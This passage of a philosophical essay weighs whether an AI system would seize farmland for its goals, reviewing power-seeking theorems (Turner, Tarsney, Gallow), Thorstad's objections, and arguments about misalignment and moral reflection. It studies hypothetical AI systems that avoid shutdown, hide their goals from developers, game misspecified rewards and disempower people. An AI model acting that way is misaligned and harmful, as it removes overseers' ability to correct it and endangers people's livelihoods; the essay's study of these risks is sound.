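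Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, which is roughly what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls instrumental rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because any failure comes only after the agent has given up the goal.

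A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day no longer cares about the wall. According to the paper, she is never instrumentally irrational.

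The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this "delay objection". They accept that an agent is normally irrational to leave itself without the means it will need, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will then never fail at a goal it still has. The critic answers that irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, whether or not the agent still has the goal by the time it fails to achieve that goal.

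This reply appeared in a forum rather than a journal, but it seems right for systems that maximise expected utility. Such a system scores the future with its current utility function. Suppose it makes ten paperclips a day and expects to run for ten days. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 paperclips. If it switches to making cakes tomorrow, it will make only ten paperclips. Switching is therefore worse by its current utility function, even though its new one would not count the lost paperclips. Another commenter points out that a system that scored each day by the goal it had on that day would instead have reason to give itself extremely easy goals immediately.

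Southan says the paper does not predict what AI systems will do, and he agrees that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it. He also finds it plausible that people will build systems that protect their own goals. But he argues that these systems would do so because of how people built them, not because of rationality alone, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted an argument that covers any likely superintelligence.

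The paper therefore narrows the range of systems to which the argument about farmland applies. It still applies to a system that maximises a fixed utility function, because such a system already has a reason to keep its goal. For other systems, the goal might change before the land yields a net gain. Suppose that in each period a system has a 30% chance of losing its goal of making paperclips and stopping production. The field would then be worth about 2.33 units to it, the same as for the system that discounted the future at 0.7. Above a 25% chance per period, the field would never be worth the 3 units. The risk of a goal change matters less for a small job, since a system that fills an order in an afternoon needs to keep its goal only that long.

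The timing argument may prove too much, though, because it seems to apply equally to survival. An agent that lets people switch it off has no goals by the time the paperclips fail to appear, so the argument would weaken the threat route too. But by the same reasoning, someone who wants above all to finish a novel and knowingly drinks poison halfway through makes no mistake about means and ends. That implication seems like a reason to doubt the argument.

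### Tasks with an end and standing objectives

Recent technical work gives some support to the idea that developers build systems for tasks that end. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* describes agents that have to decide when to terminate, which means their work can finish. However, the paper proposes a way to think about agents and doesn't survey what companies sell. *General agents contain world models* studies agents that receive a goal as an input and choose actions to achieve it. The same agent pursues a different goal when given a different instruction, and this design doesn't require any of its goals to be open-ended.

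But the optimal agent in that paper maximises the probability of success, the same quantity as in Bostrom's argument about certainty. If training rewards success and ignores how the system achieved it, a plan that works 99.9% of the time does better than one that works 99% of the time. Developers have a commercial reason to discourage waste, since they pay for the computing power. That favours cheaper plans, but it helps farmers only if taking their land is expensive for the system or its owner.

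Commercial uses probably include both goals that can be completed and goals that can't. A customer who orders a report wants one report, while a company that uses a system to increase sales has given it a goal that more resources can always advance. Keeping a power grid running falls somewhere in between, because there is a limit to how well the system can perform each day, but the job never ends.

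Developers can also turn a job with an end into an open-ended goal by scoring it badly. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The owner wanted a clean floor, which the robot could achieve, but the robot's goal depended on the amount of dirt it cleaned up, which has no upper limit.

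Even a well-specified task doesn't determine what the trained system wants. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods could give a superintelligence any of an enormous variety of final goals, and that researchers would find these goals hard to predict or shape. Suppose developers train a system on millions of tasks, each of which ends. It might come to value completing whatever task it has been given, or completing as many tasks as possible. Both goals could produce the same behaviour in training, where someone else decides how many tasks there are. Outside training, the second goal is open-ended, and a system with that goal could use more land, energy and computers to find or create more tasks.

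## What the theorems about randomly chosen goals show

Nobody can list in advance the final goals a future system will have, so some researchers have asked what an agent would have reason to do under *most* possible goals. If nearly every goal gave an agent reason to seek power, it would matter much less which goal training produced. Several papers prove theorems of this kind. They define power in different ways, and none of the definitions refers to land or food.

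### Two rooms and a shutdown state

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, such as its position in a maze. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to a new state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives as a reward whenever it visits that state. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted reward.

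The power of a state is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from state s under the reward function R, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The total would grow without limit as γ approached 1, so the fraction in front converts it into something like a reward per step.

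The main example is a tiny maze. The agent starts at a junction that leads to a room on the left, a room on the right, and a shutdown state that it can never leave. Once it enters a room, it can't return to the junction. Each room has two spots beyond its entrance. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay at only one of them and has to step away from the other after every visit. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others.

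| Where the agent is | Power | Power at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown state | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left-hand room, at the spot where it can stay | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Right-hand room, at either spot | 2/3 | 0.67 |

One random draw between 0 and 1 averages a half, and the better of two draws averages two-thirds. In the right-hand room the agent can settle wherever the reward is higher, so it gets the better of two draws. After shutdown only one state remains, so it gets a single draw.

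These averages depend on how likely each reward function is, and with the right likelihoods even the shutdown state could be the most powerful state in the maze. Turner and colleagues therefore prove results about "most" reward functions in a special sense. They start with any reward function, consider every way of rearranging its numbers among the states, and count each arrangement equally.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. An agent values one ending at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. There are six ways to assign these values. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in four, so the agent prefers survival under twice as many assignments as it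 prefers death.

Two of the 2021 results carry most of the argument, and both hold for any discount factor:

- States with more options have more power. Suppose the futures open to an agent in state A include a copy of the futures open in state B, with only the names of the places changed. Then A has more power than B under at least as many arrangements as the reverse.
- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can reach in no other way. If the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one, entering the larger region is optimal under at least as many arrangements as entering the smaller.

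In the maze, most arrangements give the right-hand room more power than the left-hand room, and most give the left-hand room more power than shutdown. Turner and colleagues point out that the two majorities need not consist of the same arrangements.

The theorems also cover an agent that cares only about its average reward over the very long run. For any given state where such an agent could stay forever, it ends up somewhere else under most arrangements of the rewards, because it has other states to choose from. Shutdown is one of these states. In the maze, a very patient agent chooses shutdown only if it is worth more than each of the three other places where the agent can stay. If all the rewards differ, this happens in at most a quarter of the arrangements.

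Turner and colleagues mention resources only in the paper's discussion, where they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". This is the claim that bears on farmland, but they do not prove it. They write that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power, as they define it, would disempower others.

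But some of their other observations suggest that a system would tend to put off changes it can't undo. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase immediately, since that would leave it with fewer options. Paving over a field is also hard to undo, so a system keeping its options open might leave the soil alone until it knew what it wanted the land for.

The option that gives more power isn't always the better choice, either. In one small environment, going north leaves three final destinations open, while going north-east leaves only two of those three but reaches them sooner. Going north gives more power, at 3/4 against 2/3, yet it is optimal only a third of the time. Likewise, a system that could do all its work in a rented warehouse might gain options by acquiring a valley and still have no reason to do so.

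### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained systems rarely act optimally, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition. They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can switch it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that for each setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost, there are n settings that keep him alive, and no two fatal settings share any of these. Then the settings that keep him alive outnumber the fatal ones by at least n to one. A procedure that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, but a utility maximiser is, and so is a procedure that takes a number from one to six as its setting and chooses death only if the number is one.

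The condition also covers an agent that ignores its settings and picks one of the three endings at random. This agent survives two times in three because two of the endings involve surviving, but it would do nothing to stop someone who tried to switch it off. An agent can therefore count as "tending to seek power" here without resisting shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to retarget and may eventually produce agents that take power from humanity.

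According to *The Veto Variable*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This improves on counting every conceivable goal and is closer to real training, because it excludes goals that the agent's training rules out. But the result is still about shutdown, and a system could resist being switched off without wanting anyone's land.

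Both extensions leave open what a trained system is trying to do. Turner and Tadepalli caution in a footnote that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. Reward adjusts the network during training, but the resulting agent may not pursue reward in other settings. Turner went further in a later post, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), arguing that there is no good evidence or argument that future language models would become an existential risk without anyone prompting them towards a large-scale task. He does worry about people turning such models into agents and instructing them to complete large projects.

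### Random agents and four kinds of power

Tarsney objects that these theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings. Turner's agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards, and the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model divides its resources among separate regions. Tarsney's agent faces only a decision tree, a series of choices and chance events that leads to one of a finite number of outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent values a position in the tree for the lotteries it can still choose from there.

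A "random agent" maximises expected utility and picks at random between equally good options. Its utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric: swapping utilities between outcomes makes a utility function neither more nor less likely.
- It is regular: it rules out no range of utility functions in advance.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: there is zero probability that the agent values every outcome equally.

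Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. He applies these definitions to four ways of comparing the power of two positions, A and B.

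| Kind of power | A gives more power than B when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Proposition 1: strictly but not absolutely convergent |
| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie inside A's range, away from its edges | Proposition 2: absolutely convergent |
| Permuted inclusion | The inclusion test holds after renaming outcomes | Proposition 3: only weakly convergent |
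| Permuted interiority | The interiority test holds after renaming outcomes | Proposition 4: strictly but not absolutely convergent |

A system gains power by inclusion when it keeps all its existing options and gets new ones, as when it receives the keys to a barn it doesn't have to use. It may have no use for the barn, so it might not care whether it gets the keys. Power by interiority is more like having extra money or energy, which would help with *any* goal. An agent with this kind of power can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so any agent that cares about anything does better with it.

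Renaming outcomes lets us compare power over different things, such as the power to choose between wheat and barley and the power to choose between steel and glass, but it also weakens the results. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 in the probabilities for going up gives the first of these two options, so going down counts as offering everything that going up does and more. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down, so an agent with randomly chosen goals is equally likely to do either.

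Propositions 1 and 2 imply that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that has more power in the interiority sense. They also give some support to the idea that survival is a convergent goal, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could generally get the same lottery by doing nothing. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, because treating money or energy as useful for every possible goal takes quite a bit of idealisation.

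He also admits that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank a real agent's options, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. A system that seizes a farm, for example, gains the land but loses every future in which it left the farmers alone.

### What easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents want

Proposition 5 shows that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict, even weakly, which of the two a random agent will choose. Tarsney's proof works for any number of outcomes above two, and an example with four is enough to illustrate it.

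Suppose an agent can have one of two powers. With the power to exclude, it rules out one outcome, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3. With the power to favour, it raises one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6. An easy-to-please agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0. Their expected utilities are:

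| Agent | Power to exclude | Power to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent would rather have the power to exclude the one outcome it dislikes, while a hard-to-please agent would rather have the power to favour the one it wants. A distribution that meets all three of Tarsney's conditions can make almost every random agent easy to please, or almost every one hard to please. The conditions alone therefore don't settle which power a random agent is more likely to choose.

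This has some bearing on goals that a system can complete. If a system's goal is to make a thousand paperclips, any future that contains them is good enough, so the system mainly needs protection from the few futures that don't. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, most futures may be poor compared with the best one, so it has more use for the ability to steer towards a particular result.

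The comparison is easier for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. This is at least as good as any other position for every agent that maximises expected utility. Power close to this is nearly as attractive, and Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most such agents unless they were already doing very well or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

The paperclip maker in the earlier example was already doing well in this sense. It was assured of 1,000 paperclips, so it would take the farms only if its chance of success was above about 91%.

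Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from his results about a world where many agents hold power and none can hope for near-absolute power. The results are most informative about a machine that could take farmland almost at will, which is also the case where the region model's conclusion was clearest.

### Whether one agent's power reduces another's

Even absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines a group of people ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any other toppings someone suggested. Any one of them could therefore be certain of getting any order they suggested, so everyone in the group has absolute power over the pizza.

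The example depends on the deference. If people want different toppings and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting pineapple only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney finds it plausible that power is then at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss. He leaves the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal to future work. Turner and colleagues cite experiments with games in which an agent whose objective was to minimise a human player's ability to influence events behaved like an adversary. This doesn't show that an agent seeking power for itself would do the same.

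Using land often excludes other people more than having power does. If an AI system fills a field with computers, nobody can grow wheat there. But a system could have the ability to use any field and still leave them all to farmers. The theorems are about that ability, so they don't show whether a system would actually take farmland.

### Gallow's three biases

Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks which acts would be rational given its desires. He counts an act as convergent in a minimal sense if Sia is more likely to choose it than it would be by chance. With four acts available, chance is 25%, so a 30% probability is enough, even though Sia would do something else 70% of the time.

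Gallow finds that rationality biases Sia towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that provide more choices later. The argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* conflicts with the bias towards keeping desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or acquiring resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

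Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues less than he first appears to. If taking a field leads to one set of outcomes and leaving it leads to another, randomly chosen desires are no more likely to favour one than the other. If taking the field also gives Sia more choices later, the bias towards later choices favours taking it. Gallow accepts that gaining choices and gaining resources may overlap in particular decisions, but denies that they are the same thing.

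Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might also close off some of Sia's options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow adds that a bias towards keeping options open is different from a bias towards maximising the chance that they stay open. For example, a system might prefer not to lose access to a field without having any reason to drive out the people who could one day deny it access.

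Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that it would be willing to do so. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this suggestion already assumes something about Sia's desires. That is a fair point about agents with entirely random desires. It has less force against the paperclip maker in the earlier examples, because its cost of taking a field is the paperclips it could have made instead.

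Gallow also complains that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his own definitions don't depend on the agent's particular ends, and that his propositions are informative because they imply a willingness to make sacrifices or take risks for power. The reply seems right, but a system willing to take some risk for power may accept only very small risks, and stopping humans from producing food might require larger ones.

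### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad accepts the mathematics in Turner and colleagues' paper but denies that it supports the catastrophic pursuit claim. His first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown. A system's resistance to being switched off would matter if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but that resistance gives no reason to think that it would try. The paper's definition of power doesn't provide a reason either. Under that definition, an agent seeks power by putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

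Thorstad raises another objection, about counting the arrangements under which an option is optimal. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available in both rooms of the maze. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal under at least as many arrangements as entering either room.

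If they accept this result, telling such agents about Dreamland would be an easy way to make them safe. They could reply instead that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but making it means giving up the way of counting states that made shutdown look so unattractive.

The share of arrangements that favour taking farmland can depend on how the modeller divides up the outcomes, even if the land itself is the same. Suppose a modeller lists four outcomes for a valley, one in which farmers grow wheat and three in which a system uses the land for solar panels, computers or warehouses. If every outcome has a different value, three-quarters of the ways of assigning those values to the outcomes favour taking the land. If the modeller then splits the wheat outcome into nine,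 one for each variety the system could order from the farmers, three-quarters favour leaving the land to the farmers.

A defender of the theorems could answer that controlling the valley would still leave the system more options, since it could then grow any of the nine varieties itself. That may well be true, but it suggests only that the system would want control, not that it would use that control to stop the farming.

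Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the arrangements favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would make it avoid shutdown, but this doesn't mean that its designers were lucky, because its training may have made those other values very unlikely.

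Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, acknowledging that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar also respond in part by considering only goals compatible with training.

Tarsney describes Gallow's arguments and Thorstad's 2024 criticisms as primarily negative, since they find a lack of support for convergence but don't try to refute it. He offers his propositions as some of the missing support. He doesn't claim to have shown that the goals of real systems will be anything close to random. Their values could make them disinclined to seek power, or make their power harmless. Thorstad's objection to predicting what trained systems will do by counting possible goals therefore largely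 stands.

### What the farmland argument still needs

We can't apply these theorems to farmland without a reason to think that training leaves systems with goals that give little weight to people. Most random goals would give people little weight, since very few would happen to protect a wheat harvest. But developers don't choose goals at random, and a bias in training could make protective goals common or rare. Evidence about trained systems would be much more useful here than a larger count of possible goals.

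The argument also needs premises about the land. Taking a farm must make possible more of what the system wants than it rules out, and the net gain must be larger than it would be from taking a desert. The system must also want to use the land in a way that excludes crops. Gaining the right to decide how the land is used would fit the theorems just as well, and a system with that right might let the farmers carry on.

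Finally, the argument has to account for how strongly each arrangement favours an action. Turner and colleagues count only how many arrangements favour it, so a tiny margin counts as much as an enormous one. Suppose nine in ten arrangements favour taking a field, but each by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system can expect 0.5 if it leaves the field alone. If taking the field carried a 1% risk of losing everything, the expected score would fall by about 0.005, and all of those arrangements would favour leaving it alone.

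## Whether a system that finds resources useful would take them at human expense

Step 3 of the argument is that a system with a use for farmland would take it even at people's expense. Thorstad's example of robbing a bank is relevant to this step. He has a use for the money, but his concern for other people and for the law keeps him from taking it. He admits that he might occasionally compromise on these concerns, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain.

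Suppose a man considering a robbery values the money at 10 and the harm to other people at −40, so the robbery comes to −30. Proving that money helps with a hundred more projects might raise the 10, but we would still know nothing about how much weight he gives the harm. Similarly, the power theorems suggest at most that control over land would be useful to many agents. Whether a system would starve people to get it depends on what else the system values, and how much.

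The example doesn't show that AI systems would be like Thorstad, who got his scruples from a human upbringing. Anyone who defends the catastrophic pursuit claim therefore needs a premise about what AI systems will value.

### The argument from misalignment

Thorstad calls the usual attempt to supply this premise the argument from misalignment. He finds it in the work of Joe Carlsmith, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, all of whom write about catastrophic risks from AI. It has two premises:

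1. People will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents.
2. Misaligned agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The catastrophic pursuit claim follows from these premises. Carlsmith uses them in a longer argument about the years up to 2070. Its other premises include that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.

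For the argument to work, "misaligned" has to mean the same thing in both premises. Ngo and Bales count a goal as misaligned if it is undesirable from a human perspective, which makes the first premise easy to believe. But that definition also covers Thorstad's green-tea system, which wouldn't disempower anyone. In a passage Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith writes that an agent pursuing problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain power, "other things equal". Other things may not be equal if the agent cares about people having food.

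Thorstad suggests two stronger kinds of misalignment that would make the second premise plausible. One is *catastrophic underweighting*, where a system treats some forms of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. The other is *rapid swamping*, where a system values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of progress on it outweighs the loss to people.

In the earlier example, the paperclip maker stood to gain 96 paperclips over 100 periods by taking a farm. The table shows its net gain from taking the land if it also places a value, measured in paperclips, on the food people get from that farm. It gives results for the original yield and then for a yield of 10,000 paperclips.

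| Value placed on people's food | Farm yields 96 | Farm yields 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +96: takes it | +10,000: takes it |
| 50 | +46: takes it | +9,950: takes it |
| 500 | −404: leaves it | +9,500: takes it |

The system in the middle row cares enough about the farmers that it would give up 49 paperclips to save their harvest, but that is too little to stop it from taking the farm. The system in the bottom row leaves the farm alone until the yield rises, when its unchanged concern for people no longer outweighs the paperclips.

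Five hundred paperclips sell for a few dollars, so a system that values a farm's harvest at 500 paperclips badly undervalues it. But if taking the farm would yield only 96 paperclips, that system leaves it alone, just as a system that values the harvest at five million would. Good conduct when a system has little to gain is therefore weak evidence of what it would do later.

Swamping also requires the gain to grow faster than the harm. That happens if the system runs for about 10,000 periods instead of 100, or if better machinery makes the land about a hundred times as productive, because the same harvest is at stake throughout. It doesn't happen if the system merely takes more farms. Taking 104 of them would yield 9,984 paperclips, but the lost harvests, at 500 each, would count for 52,000, so the system would leave them all. If it instead counted the loss of any number of farms as 500 at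 most, taking five together would still not be worthwhile, but taking six would. If the total value it placed on paperclips could never exceed 400, nothing it could make from the farm would outweigh a harvest valued at 500.

### How a system could come to care too little

Misalignment can come from a misspecified reward. Developers can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward something that usually goes along with it. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test treatments. In a real experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for having as few visibly dry tomato plants as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Anything the reward leaves out can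 end up with a weight of zero, as in the top row of the table.

Goals can also generalise wrongly. An agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, so it chopped as fast as it could, and in new environments it destroyed the forest. The same could happen with food if people had plenty to eat throughout a system's training, because the system would have had no chance to learn how much to give up to protect their harvests.

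Developers could correct either fault if they noticed it, but they may not notice. Advanced systems are hard to interpret, and an agent with bad goals may have reason to hide them. Thorstad says that a system that aimed to disempower people would hardly benefit from announcing its plans.

He accepts that all of this will happen to some degree, but doubts that it will produce underweighting or swamping on the scale the argument requires. He argues that rewards go dramatically wrong when designers have to hard-code them as simple formulas, and that a superintelligent system might not need its goals in that form. Wrong generalisations become rarer as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations in training, much as they do in people. No existing example comes close to the necessary scale, and many involve very simple systems. He is surely right that a key collector tells us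 little about a system that has learned from most areas of human knowledge. But the lack of a large enough example is only mildly reassuring about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Understanding a harm and caring about it

Thorstad's more positive argument comes from Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023). He says they stress that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded instruction. Tarsney also cites them as holding that agents built on language models are easier to align reliably than agents trained by reinforcement learning, the method behind the tomato and key examples.

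Thorstad tested this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused, saying its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

This is thin evidence. Thorstad calls GPT-4o far from the best model, and by 2026 it was an old one. Newer models may understand morality better, but they can also do more, so GPT-4o's age doesn't clearly favour either side. The larger problem is that the model only answered a question. It had no means of giving anyone a tumour and lost nothing by refusing. A system with hidden goals would have had good reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad's remark about concealment implies.

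A common reply is that a system can understand a value without being motivated by it. Carlsmith attributes misalignment to a system's objectives, which better knowledge of ethics need not change. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but they don't expect current methods to produce one that does by default. The danger they describe is indifference. An indifferent system could still understand hunger, and the one they imagine would need to know what people object to, because it avoids doing anything that might unsettle them until they can no longer stop it. According to Thorstad, Ngo and Bales also worry that misaligned agents would deceive people about their goals.

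Häggström (2021) makes this reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, using the example of a superintelligent Go player. The player correctly works out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but its likely reaction is "Yes, but so what, I care about winning Go games". Similarly, a paperclip maker that places no value on food could predict every death in a famine, and its net gain from taking the farm would still be 96.

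The reply is less damaging to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini than it looks, because their case, as Thorstad presents it, concerns how systems interpret what people ask for. An agent that maximises a formula ignores whatever the formula omits, whereas a language model has to work out what the person meant. If training has given it the aim of doing what people mean, then knowing that people who order paperclips don't want a famine will change what it does. Moral understanding protects the farmers only when a system has that aim, or some other concern for people. How reliably training produces such an aim or concern is still disputed.

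### Whether reflection would correct a bad goal

Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent system would see for itself that its goal was a poor one. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for catastrophe depends on two different meanings of "intelligence". The premise that superintelligent AI would escape human control assumes *general* intelligence, like a person's but greater. The other premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. This is plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end, but a general intelligence could also think about its ends. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal, and on this view so could a machine that surpasses people at nearly everything.

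Müller and Cannon consider a vastly improved Go program. Those who warn of catastrophe expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a program that considers only the board will never think of power stations or farms, and that one able to think of them should also be able to ask whether winning is worth it. They grant that a purely instrumental system could still do significant damage, and that they may have made a mistake.

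Häggström answers that the system can certainly ask the question, but its present goal is the only standard it has for answering it. If its utility is the number of games it wins, the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, other things equal, is false. Greater intelligence would make the system less likely to believe that statement, just as it would make the system less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström does describe a case in which a paperclip maximiser changes its goal. A stronger AI threatens to destroy it and its paperclips, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts in order to secure the paperclips.

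If morality is objective, a system that finds resources useful might still not take them at human expense. Häggström argues that this would require three things to be true together: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a stable goal of making paperclips is possible. Müller and Cannon say that anyone who supposes a system could have moral insight without moral motivation needs to argue for it. They point out that Kant thought greater rationality brings better moral motivation, while Hume denied it.

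Even a system that acted on moral truth might not leave the farms alone. Häggström recalls the possibility, raised in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, that the right morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral system would then have reason to turn matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, and wheat fields presumably produce none. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested giving up almost the whole accessible universe for this purpose and keeping the Milky Way for people and animals.

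Häggström's argument seems stronger for an ideal maximiser. Müller and Cannon show that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals, but not that reflection would lead it to care about people. Trained systems may have less consistent goals, however. People revise their goals, which Häggström attributes partly to confusion about what they want. If training produces similarly confused values, reflection could change a system's goals, which might make the farmers safer or put them in more danger.

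### An aversion to seizing things

Thorstad might refuse to rob the bank because it is robbery, whatever the outcome. The agents in Tarsney's theorems value only final outcomes, so they can't have such a scruple. Tarsney considers adding an aversion to seeking power, and concedes that if it could be arbitrarily strong, there is no kind of power that every agent would choose. But he thinks that if we know nothing about a system's preferences, it is natural to suppose that the system is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. On balance, such agents might still be more likely to choose power.

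Suppose that seizing a farm is worth 96 to an AI system because it helps the system make paperclips, and that the system also values the seizure itself at −500, 0 or +500, each equally likely. The total value is then −404, 96 or 596, so the system takes the farm in two of the three cases.

The symmetry depends on ignorance that developers don't have. They have reasons to train systems not to steal, and hardly any reason to train them to enjoy stealing. If eight systems in ten came out averse, one neutral and one attracted, only two in ten would take the farm. That could still be far too many, since one failure might be enough. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. He is unsure whether it will be hard to remove such tendencies reliably. He would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when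 its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. Answering that would require well-founded assumptions about its preferences.

A large enough gain can also outweigh an aversion of fixed size. An aversion of −500 stops the system from taking a farm that yields 96 paperclips, but not one that yields 10,000. An absolute refusal to take land by force would hold at any yield, though it wouldn't prevent the system from buying the land.

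### Taking more when less would do

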